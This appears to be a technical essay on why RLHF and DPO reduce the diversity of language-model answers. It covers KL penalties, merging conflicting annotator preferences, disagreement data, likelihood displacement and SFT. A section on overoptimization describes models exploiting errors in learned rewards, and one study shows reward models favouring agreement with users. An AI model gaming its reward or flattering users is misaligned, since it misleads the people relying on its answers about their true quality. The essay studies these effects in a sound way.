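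Amplification is useful when raters disagree by mistake. Raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If four in five raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the fifth misreads it, the model should give the correct answer nearly every time. But the formula contains only p, so it treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from carelessness or conviction. The 20 percent who disagree with the majority about whether to lie to a dying mother may understand the question fully.

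### Preference collapse with a perfect reward

A small β favours the raters' majority preference, but a heavily skewed reference model can override it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this override "preference collapse", in which a minority preference gets almost no probability. They show that it can occur even with an oracle reward, one that represents human preferences without error. Hiring more annotators or fitting a better reward model would therefore not prevent it.

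When β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split, the trained model reproduces the annotators' proportions exactly. Suppose that, at the same β, the reference model recommends the truth in 99 percent of samples, while 80 percent of annotators prefer the merciful lie. Multiplying the reference model's odds of 99 to 1 by the annotators' odds of 1 to 4 gives odds of about 25 to 1 in favour of the truth. The trained model therefore recommends the truth 96 percent of the time, even though the reward is perfect and most annotators prefer the lie. As the reference model approaches certainty, the annotators' effect on the trained model shrinks toward zero.

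Lowering β to 0.1 in this example replaces one distortion with the other, making the lie about 10,600 times as likely as the other answer. A β of about 0.23 would reproduce the annotators' 80/20 split, but only for this question. A question on which the reference model is evenly split needs a β of 1, and training uses one value for all prompts.

Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly reference models distribute probability between responses. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference model often assigned one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer texts have lower probabilities.

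That explanation also limits what the measurement shows. A long reply and a short reply that both recommend telling the truth can differ in probability by a factor of a billion. For moral questions, the relevant quantity is the total probability of all replies that recommend each course of action, which can't be found by comparing two individual texts. The experiment shows that reference models assign extremely uneven probabilities to particular texts, but it doesn't show whether they are as uneven between opinions.

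### The KL penalty as cause and as brake

Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty as a cause of lost diversity, and Xiao and colleagues trace the algorithmic bias they describe to it. But Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in their analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, find that the penalty preserves variety, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. They trained a one-layer Transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 points, with a reward for each valid path. Without a KL penalty, the variety of the model's paths kept falling even after it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training problems.

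*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum of the penalized objective. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero, which is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. An answer that appears once in a million samples, or once in 10^43, still has nonzero probability, but for anyone using the model it has in practice disappeared.

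The two sides are describing different parts of the same term. The penalty splits into two pieces:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)]

Here H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers. The entropy piece favours variety, and the other piece favours answers that are likely under the reference model. The penalty limits collapse in that it contains the only part of the objective that favours variety. But β multiplies both pieces, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also ties the model more closely to the reference model's most likely answers. Slocum and colleagues' proposed remedy, soft preference learning, gives the two pieces separate coefficients.

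The table shows how this works for a reference model that recommends the truth in 90 percent of samples.

| β | Share for truth if 60% of annotators prefer truth | Share for truth if 60% prefer the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 0.3% |

If the annotators and the reference model favor the same reply, a larger β always gives more variety, but never more than the reference model had. No β gives a 60/40 split in this case. If they favor different replies, variety is greatest at a β of about 0.18, where the two replies are equally likely, and decreases as β moves away from that value in either direction.

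GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in general, this crossing point occurs where the reward gap equals β times the gap in log-probability under the reference model. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the lower-scoring one a higher probability. The condition predicts a switch at a β of 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They conclude that β mainly determines whether the policy favours answers that are already likely under the reference model or answers with a higher reward. Its effect on variety depends on how those two sets of answers overlap.

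Experiments with language models provide some evidence that the KL penalty helps preserve diversity. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary RLHF, the entropy of its output rose from 0.92 to 1.01 to 1.05 as they increased the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0. The increase is small, and Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend in a LLaMA summarizer, whose output became less varied as β rose.

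The penalty also discourages the loss of a viewpoint much less than the loss of varied wording. If the reference model is evenly split between two views, a model that drops one of them diverges from it by only log 2, or 0.69 nats. At a β of 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.07 units of reward. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the remaining view, always giving it raises the average reward by about 0.20, which more than offsets the penalty. The penalty for settling on one exact text is far larger. If the reference model gives a paragraph a log-probability of −100, repeating that paragraph every time produces a divergence of 100 nats, or a penalty of 10 units of reward.

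This asymmetry resembles what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, whose answers became less varied in meaning but not in wording. But Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage has no KL penalty, so the asymmetry can't fully explain that result.

### Reverse and forward KL

Some researchers agree that a penalty is needed but attribute diversity collapse to its direction. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over answers from the model being trained. The "forward" divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference model and grows without limit as the trained model's probability for any of those answers approaches zero.

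The usual intuition is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL is "mode-covering". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this using a target distribution with several peaks. A model that minimizes reverse KL can concentrate on one peak and miss the others, while a model that minimizes forward KL has to spread out to cover them all. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), however, notes that mode-seeking divergences often perform better, and proposes a version of DPO that strengthens mode-seeking.

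Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present experimental evidence against reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. Models trained with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while those trained with forward KL produced several. The reverse KL models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and they solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before training.

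It is hard to attribute these results to the direction of the KL term alone. Models trained without a KL term had similar losses, so reverse KL can't be the only cause. The method that Li and colleagues recommend also changes more than the direction. It first sorts the training problems by whether the starting model can already solve them. It then trains the model to stay close to the starting model's stored correct answers on the solved problems, and drops the penalty on the harder ones. Training on these stored answers could preserve variety by itself.

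GX-Chen and colleagues object to the intuition behind the comparison. That intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A bell curve can't match both peaks, so the choice of divergence determines which error results. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, and for such a model both divergences reach their minimum of zero only when the model matches the target exactly.

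Maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to a target distribution, which can have more than one peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this equivalence with a reward that makes the target a mixture of two bell curves. A perfectly optimized model would reproduce both. If such a model gives only one kind of answer, the target itself must have one dominant peak.

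Reversing the penalty therefore matters because it changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward penalty is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula contains no exponential, so low-scoring answers lose probability much more slowly. For the 80/20 split with an even reference and a β of 0.1, it leaves the minority with about 3.5 percent of samples, compared with 0.0001 percent under reverse KL. The same β doesn't impose equally strong penalties in the two directions, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It gives the advocates of forward KL a better argument than the mode-covering intuition does.

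Even so, the direction of the KL penalty alone does not guarantee diversity. Under either penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so a rare correct solution stays rare. When β is small enough, the highest-scoring answers dominate under both. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that the reference model's imbalance carries over under any f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL. They add that when the reference model gives the answers equal probability and β is 1, only reverse KL can reproduce the raters' proportions exactly. In the 80/20 example, forward KL at a β of 1 gives about 76/24.

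More variety doesn't always improve performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reverse KL did better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that forward KL preserves more kinds of solution, but the extra kinds may not be good ones.

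### Maximizing average reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look past the penalty altogether and argue that maximizing average reward is itself the source of collapse. In their account, the KL penalty merely opposes a pressure that was already there. They analyze a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and adjusts their probabilities continuously to raise the average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

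d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common outcome receives a larger push than a rare one with the same advantage. Its lead grows, which makes the next push larger still.

This matters most when several answers are equally good. Maximizing average reward gives no reason to prefer one mixture of the best answers to another, so a varied model and a repetitive one would both be optimal. Which one results depends on the learning process. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04, so the more common answer's lead grows even though its reward is no higher.

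For tied answers, the equation from Sinha and colleagues supports a milder conclusion than their claim that collapse is inevitable under this process. The advantages of the correct answers shrink as the wrong ones disappear, so the drift slows. If every answer earns the same reward from the start, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The result also holds only for the unpenalized objective, although they say it holds regardless of entropy or KL regularization. Adding either term changes the equation and can raise the probability of a neglected answer.

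Chance can further reduce the variety of a model's answers. Wang and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, each step of their algorithm is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just produced. If one path happens to appear more often in a batch, the model trains on it more and then produces it more often, and nothing corrects the imbalance. This feedback is the most plausible reason why variety kept falling in their experiment after accuracy reached 100 percent, when the average change in each path's probability should have been zero.

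A test by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that such effects occur in language models too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL regularization, across a range of β values, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, implying that a few settled on 2. The target distribution can't explain those few, because with equal rewards it keeps the starting model's ratio and so still favours 1. The learning process must have moved those runs away from the target, in the way that Sinha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe.

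### Training that stops before the optimum

The formulas for majority amplification and preference collapse describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier and may lose much less variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, using a separate reward model. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 functionally distinct answers per prompt on a test of creative questions. It gave 3.96 after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and 3.88 after RLOO, a related algorithm. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so the experiment shows no clear loss. Semantic variety fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, and variety in wording rose.

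These results are hard to reconcile with a prediction of near-certain collapse, unless the run stopped far from its target. Qwen3-1.7B had also already been post-trained and could have lost variety then, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping training early can reduce the bias but can't eliminate it, because each further step still moves the model towards a biased target. Stopping early also limits how much the model learns from the preferences. A run stopped a tenth of the way through may keep most of the reference model's variety only because the model has changed so little.

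Developers also don't always hold β fixed. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the researchers who first applied RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. β rose by up to 2 percent per step if the model had moved too far from the reference and fell by up to 2 percent if it had stayed too close. In such a run, the power of 10 or 100 in the majority-amplification formula applies only if β settles within the usual range and training then continues until the model reaches its target.

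## One learned reward for people who disagree

The formula for the optimum takes the reward as given, but developers have to build the reward from the choices of annotators who disagree. Standard methods reduce those choices to one number per answer. Critics object that this number merges conflicting values into a single ranking and contains errors that further training exploits. DPO skips the separate reward model but has a related fault in that its loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

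### Fitting one score to conflicting votes

A reward model's input is a prompt and an answer, with no information about who judged the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's income or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

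Suppose annotators compare three replies to the question about the brother in prison. 55 percent of them care most about honesty, and rank telling the truth first, changing the subject second and lying last. The other 45 percent care most about the mother's comfort, and rank changing the subject first, lying second and telling the truth last. The table shows the fitted rewards and the target distribution for a reference model that gives each reply a probability of one third.

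| Reply | Annotators who rank it first | Borda count | Fitted reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 55% | 0.55 | 0 | 33% | 0.5% |
| Change of subject | 45% | 0.725 | 0.53 | 55% | 99.5% |
| Lie | 0% | 0.225 | −0.99 | 12% | under 0.001% |

Most annotators prefer the truth to a change of subject, but the change of subject gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the lie. If the developers left out the lie, which no annotator ranks first, the truth would win by 55 to 45. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developers include in the comparisons.

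Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the honest majority pretended to rank the change of subject last, that response's Borda count would drop to 0.45 and the truth would win. Annotators who knew how developers used their choices could influence the trained model in this way.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is low. For the few students who need the grant, that information may decide whether they can afford college. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit. They also warn that weighting strong preferences more heavily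 can give more influence to the people with the most extreme views.

Merging annotators' preferences into one reward does not necessarily reduce variety. At a β of 1, the target distribution in the example has an effective number of 2.6 replies, compared with 2.0 for the annotators' first choices. Variety almost disappears only at a β of 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power. The merged reward determines which reply is most likely, and the small β concentrates nearly all the probability on that reply.

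### The argument that one reward cannot represent a divided population

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present the problem as an impossibility result. They divide the population into groups, each with its own reward. Fitting one reward to everyone's choices reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. For a group u, they show that

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η_u) / 4D

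Here φ* are the parameters of the shared reward, φ_u are those of the group's own reward, η_u is the group's share of the population, and D is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. The term ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. For a small group with unusual preferences, the shared reward is therefore far from the group's own. Another theorem extends this result to the trained language model, showing that it gives such a group less reward than a model trained for that group alone.

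Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no single model can fully satisfy two groups that want opposite answers, however many reward models its developers fit. The objection specific to a single reward is that the size of each group determines how the model compromises between them. The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose also trains one language model, but it fits a separate reward for each group and maximizes the reward of the worst-off group.

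In their GPT-2 experiment, the minority's preference had less influence than merging alone would predict. They simulated preferences over film reviews, with 80 percent of annotators wanting positive reviews and 20 percent wanting short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but too long. However, the majority was nearly indifferent to length. If length and sentiment were unrelated, about 60 percent of all choices should have favoured the shorter review, and an accurate shared reward would have favoured brevity too. Since a review can be both positive and short, this neglect of the minority must come partly from how well the reward model learned the weaker preference, or from the later training.

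A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B as the base model and GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the shared reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, this accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. After PPO training, GPT-4, judging from the minority's point of view, chose the trained model's answers over the base model's in only 45 percent of comparisons, down from 52 percent with equal groups. These comparisons used only 50 prompts, and simulated users may have more consistent preferences than real people. The results show that the minority lost influence, but they don't show that the model's answers to a single prompt became less varied.

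Merging can also affect a single annotator pool that works under two sets of instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained for helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained for harmlessness. The rate for the model trained on both was 25 percent, a compromise that neither group of annotators was told to make.

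### How much of the disagreement is real

The case against merging preferences into one reward depends on how much annotators' views differ, as opposed to how often they make mistakes. Either could produce the 37 percent disagreement rate in HH-RLHF. If everyone shares the same view but each rater independently makes a mistake 24 percent of the time, two raters will disagree on about 37 percent of comparisons. If nobody makes mistakes but 24 percent of people sincerely hold the minority view on each question, the rate is the same.

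One way to separate these cases is to read the answers people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per comparison. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed over which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in samples from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per comparison.

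| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Most of the disagreements reflected sensible differences in taste or in how people understood the request, which is a reason not to treat them all as mistakes. But few of these differences are moral. Two annotators may disagree about whether the reply to a grieving child should use headings and still agree completely on whether to tell the mother the truth. The authors classified only 50 comparisons from each dataset for the final check, and they agreed with each other moderately well.

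Many apparent disagreements are also closer to indifference than to conflict. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B and could declare a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. In the remaining quarter, one group declared a tie and the other picked a winner. If annotators had to pick a winner every time, many of these ties would become disagreements. The prompts covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so opposite verdicts may be more common on moral questions.

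Another approach is to check whether individual annotators rate consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets for cases in which one annotator had rated similar prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful requests, the figure was 36 percent, although some of those pairs differed in meaning. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

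These results are a serious problem for treating every minority vote as a minority value, but they don't show that people have no moral views. When the requests in PluriHarms meant the same thing, annotators' ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time. Some changes of mind may also reflect real considerations. One annotator gave a rating of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

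Inconsistency also does not fully average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering by consistency could remove people with moderate views along with careless ones.

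In Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average benefit if random influences affect all answers equally and independently. The ranking can be wrong when the disagreement depends on the answer, as it does when a group consistently cares about something that others do not.

Reward models are poor at telling divided opinion from consensus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict ratings on a five-point scale. When they trained on majority-vote labels, the predicted gap between two HelpSteer2 answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap for strong disagreement was therefore closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie. Training on every annotator's label did not fix this.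 When annotators disagree, the reward gap is already too large before it is divided by β, so amplification is worse than the formula for an accurate reward predicts.

### Overoptimization

The learned reward also makes errors, and these can lead to overoptimization, in which a model's score on the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues made this pattern well known in a 2022 study of RLHF, and Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to DPO and similar methods in 2024. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain that annotators judge only a small part of the possible text. As training moves a model away from that part, it produces answers for which the learned reward is inaccurate.

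Small errors in the learned reward matter because they enter the formula for the optimum exponentially. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus an error e, the target distribution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(e/β), in addition to the factor for the true reward. With a β of 0.05, overrating an answer by 0.5 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, relative to an answer without the error. Training uses only the learned reward, so it favors an overrated answer as much as one that deserves the same score.

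Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this, and propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty grows with the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers, whereas KL grows with the average of that ratio's logarithm. The added penalty therefore rises much more when training makes a rare answer common. Their method, χPO, adds it through a one-line change to the DPO loss.

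Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1, while every other answer scores 0. With a KL penalty and a β of 0.05, the target distribution gives that answer 99.8 percent of the probability. With the combined penalty and the same β, it appears about once in 55,000 samples.

The researchers compared the two methods on TL;DR summaries. With a β of 0.05, DPO's win rate fell from 56 to 38 percent as training increased from one pass over the data to four, while χPO's fell from 57 to 48 percent. With a β of 0.005, DPO's win rate was 15 percent after one pass and 0.5 percent after four, but χPO's stayed between 50 and 53 percent. This is good evidence that a stronger penalty can protect quality.

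The combined penalty would do much less to preserve a minority view. In the 80/20 example, with an evenly split reference model and a β of 0.1, it raises the minority answer's share only from 0.0001 percent to about 0.0007 percent. The chi-squared term mainly limits how much an answer can gain, and an answer that starts at 50 percent can at most double. A method can therefore prevent overoptimization and still let a common view disappear.

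### Features that reward models favour

Overoptimization can make answers alike when the same feature raises the score of almost any answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-it on 71,600 comparisons, after removing answers that contained the format they were studying. They then added about 500 comparisons, or 0.7 percent, in which only the preferred answer contained bold text. The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher in 88 percent of otherwise identical pairs, up from 57.5 percent. Adding a similar number of comparisons favouring lists raised the figure for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent.

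Training a Llama-3-8B model against a reward biased toward bold text and lists made both more common. PPO and iterative DPO, which score new answers during training, increased them more than ordinary DPO did. The researchers point out that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so optimization changes the format first.

A small reward bonus can make a format nearly universal. Suppose a reference model uses lists in 30 percent of its answers, and the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with a list. With a β of 0.05, lists would appear in 96 percent of answers at the optimum. The model could still recommend the truth in some answers and the lie in others, using lists for both. Format bias therefore better explains why answers look alike than why they express the same view.

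Other biases come closer to affecting views. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench2 benchmark. All five favoured direct answers over uncertain ones, even when the answers were wrong. Adding an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. The questions had known answers, but on a moral question the same bias would penalize a reply that admits the case is difficult.

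The reward models also favoured agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the model favoured the user's answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Rewarding agreement would make answers to each prompt more uniform, while answers to different users would remain varied. For example, a child who says that honesty matters most would always get advice to tell the truth, and a child who wants to spare the mother would always get advice to lie.

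Reward models can have opposite biases. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured long answers, whereas several newer ones penalized them, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also measured whether rewards correlate with how much more likely an answer is under one language model than under a panel of others. This comparison removes much of the general predictability involved in typicality bias and isolates a particular model's style. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The study did not train language models on these rewards, so it shows which features training could exploit, but not how much it would exploit them.

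Reward models also reflect preferences that did not come from their annotators. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of starting model affects the scores. They compared ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma by scoring every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models, an average of five concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

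The difference appears even between reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of the pretrained models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and it was surprisingly durable in their own training experiments. One-word answers are far from moral advice, but the finding complicates the comparison with voting because the learned reward combines the annotators' votes with a tendency already present in the pretrained model. A small β amplifies both.

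### Whether collapse requires a faulty reward

Overoptimization does not seem to be the main cause of lost variety because, in theory, the objective leads to collapse even with a perfect reward. Some experiments also show variety falling while true performance is high. In the path-finding experiment by Wang, Shen and colleagues, variety kept falling after training accuracy reached 100 percent, even though the reward checked each path directly and so contained no errors to exploit.

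Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In the summarization experiments by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF made LLaMA 7B's summaries better than those of its SFT version and much less varied. Overoptimization had therefore not yet erased the gains from RLHF, although the reward model may already have favoured some wrong features.

In another example, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well written but repeatedly used the same name, gender and family relationship. Training on the same dataset with a separate coefficient for entropy produced more varied stories, so errors in the data cannot fully explain the difference.

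Overoptimization can still add to the loss of variety, and it may determine which features survive. To measure its contribution, researchers could sample many answers at each stage of training and track their variety alongside the learned reward and a more reliable measure of quality. If most of the variety disappeared before quality peaked, overoptimization could account for only the rest of the loss. Repeating the run with a more accurate reward model and the same β would show whether better rewards preserve variety or only change which answers the model repeats.

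### How DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, but its loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more common. The loss, as written by Liu and colleagues, depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer becomes a tenth as likely, the difference grows and the loss falls. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability that both answers lose must go to answers outside the pair.

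A step of DPO training may not make the chosen answer more likely, because a language model can't adjust the score of each answer separately. Answers share words, ideas and parameters, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also affect similar answers, including the chosen one.

In a simple model, training on a comparison between two replies can move probability to a third. Suppose an annotator compares a gentle way of telling the mother the truth (bluntness 1) with a blunt way (bluntness 2), and chooses the gentle one. A third reply, changing the subject (bluntness 0), never appears in the data. Training can change the model only by penalizing bluntness. The table shows the probabilities as the penalty increases.

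| Reply | Bluntness | Before training | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle truth (chosen) | 1 | 40% | 37% | 21% | 3% |
| Blunt truth (rejected) | 2 | 40% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Change of subject (not compared) | 0 | 20% | 50% | 76% | 97% |

The probability of the chosen reply rises slightly at first, to 41 percent, and then falls. The DPO loss keeps improving because the probability of the rejected reply falls faster. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the gentle version and β is 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum at a penalty of 4.05. The trained model almost always changes the subject, even though every comparison was between two honest replies.

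In this model, probability moves towards answers that have even less of whatever distinguishes the rejected answer from the chosen one. More generally, suppose a vector h(y) represents the features of answer y, and the model's score for each answer is a weighted sum of its features. A training step on one pair then changes the score of answer y in proportion to

s(y) = h(y) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

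The chosen answer becomes less likely when s(chosen) is below the average of s(y) over the model's own answers. This is more likely when the two answers in a pair are very similar, because other answers may then differ more from the rejected answer than the chosen one does. Real language models also change their features during training, so the rule is only a guide to where the probability will go.

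Likelihood displacement resembles overoptimization, since both move a model towards answers that no annotator judged. In RLHF, the model would sample the change of subject during training, and the reward model would score it, though perhaps inaccurately. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset never scores it. The mathematical equivalence between DPO and RLHF doesn't prevent displacement, because one pair fixes only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not their total.

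Whether displacement reduces variety depends on where the probability goes. In the example, the effective number of replies falls from 2.9 to 1.2, and most of the probability ends up on a view that no annotator chose. If the probability spread over many unrelated answers, variety would rise, though quality might fall.

χPO uses a different function of the two probability ratios, but its loss still covers only the chosen and rejected answers, so both can fall there too. SLiC-HF, a preference method from around the same time as DPO, includes a separate term that directly raises the probability of a good answer. Such a term works against displacement. It also pulls the model towards whichever answer the developers supply as the good one, so it protects variety only if they supply several.

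## Narrowing that begins before preference training

Preference optimization starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already changed. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant can therefore make preference optimization appear responsible for a loss of diversity that happened earlier.

Researchers have suspected SFT of causing mode collapse since they first discussed the problem. The Conjecture post on text-davinci-002 first guessed that the model had overfitted a pattern in its instruction data, perhaps stock answers written to avoid alienating anyone on controversial questions, but soon concluded that this did not fully explain the behaviour. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* then tried the best-known example on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the collapse did not occur. Open model families that publish a checkpoint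 after every training stage now allow a much better test than these anecdotes.

### How fine-tuning copies a narrow source

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the share of answer y among the example answers. The SFT loss is then

−Σ q(y) · log π(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

Training can't change H(q), the entropy of the examples, so it can only lower the loss by reducing the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖π), which is lowest when the model π matches q exactly. A perfectly trained SFT model would therefore cover every answer in its data, but it would still lose variety if the data were less varied than the base model's outputs.

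Developers often take SFT answers from other language models, called teachers. Suppose a base model recommends telling the mother the truth about the brother in 60 percent of samples and the merciful lie in 40 percent. One teacher recommends the truth in 95 percent of its replies and another in 90 percent. A student trained on equal numbers of their replies would recommend the truth 92.5 percent of the time, and its effective number of recommendations would fall from 1.96 to 1.3. If the second teacher recommended the lie in 90 percent of its replies, the student would be split almost evenly between the truth and the lie.

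Adding teachers therefore increases diversity only to the extent that their answers differ. The entropy of an equal mixture of K teachers is at most their average entropy plus log K, so a second teacher can at most double the effective number of answers.

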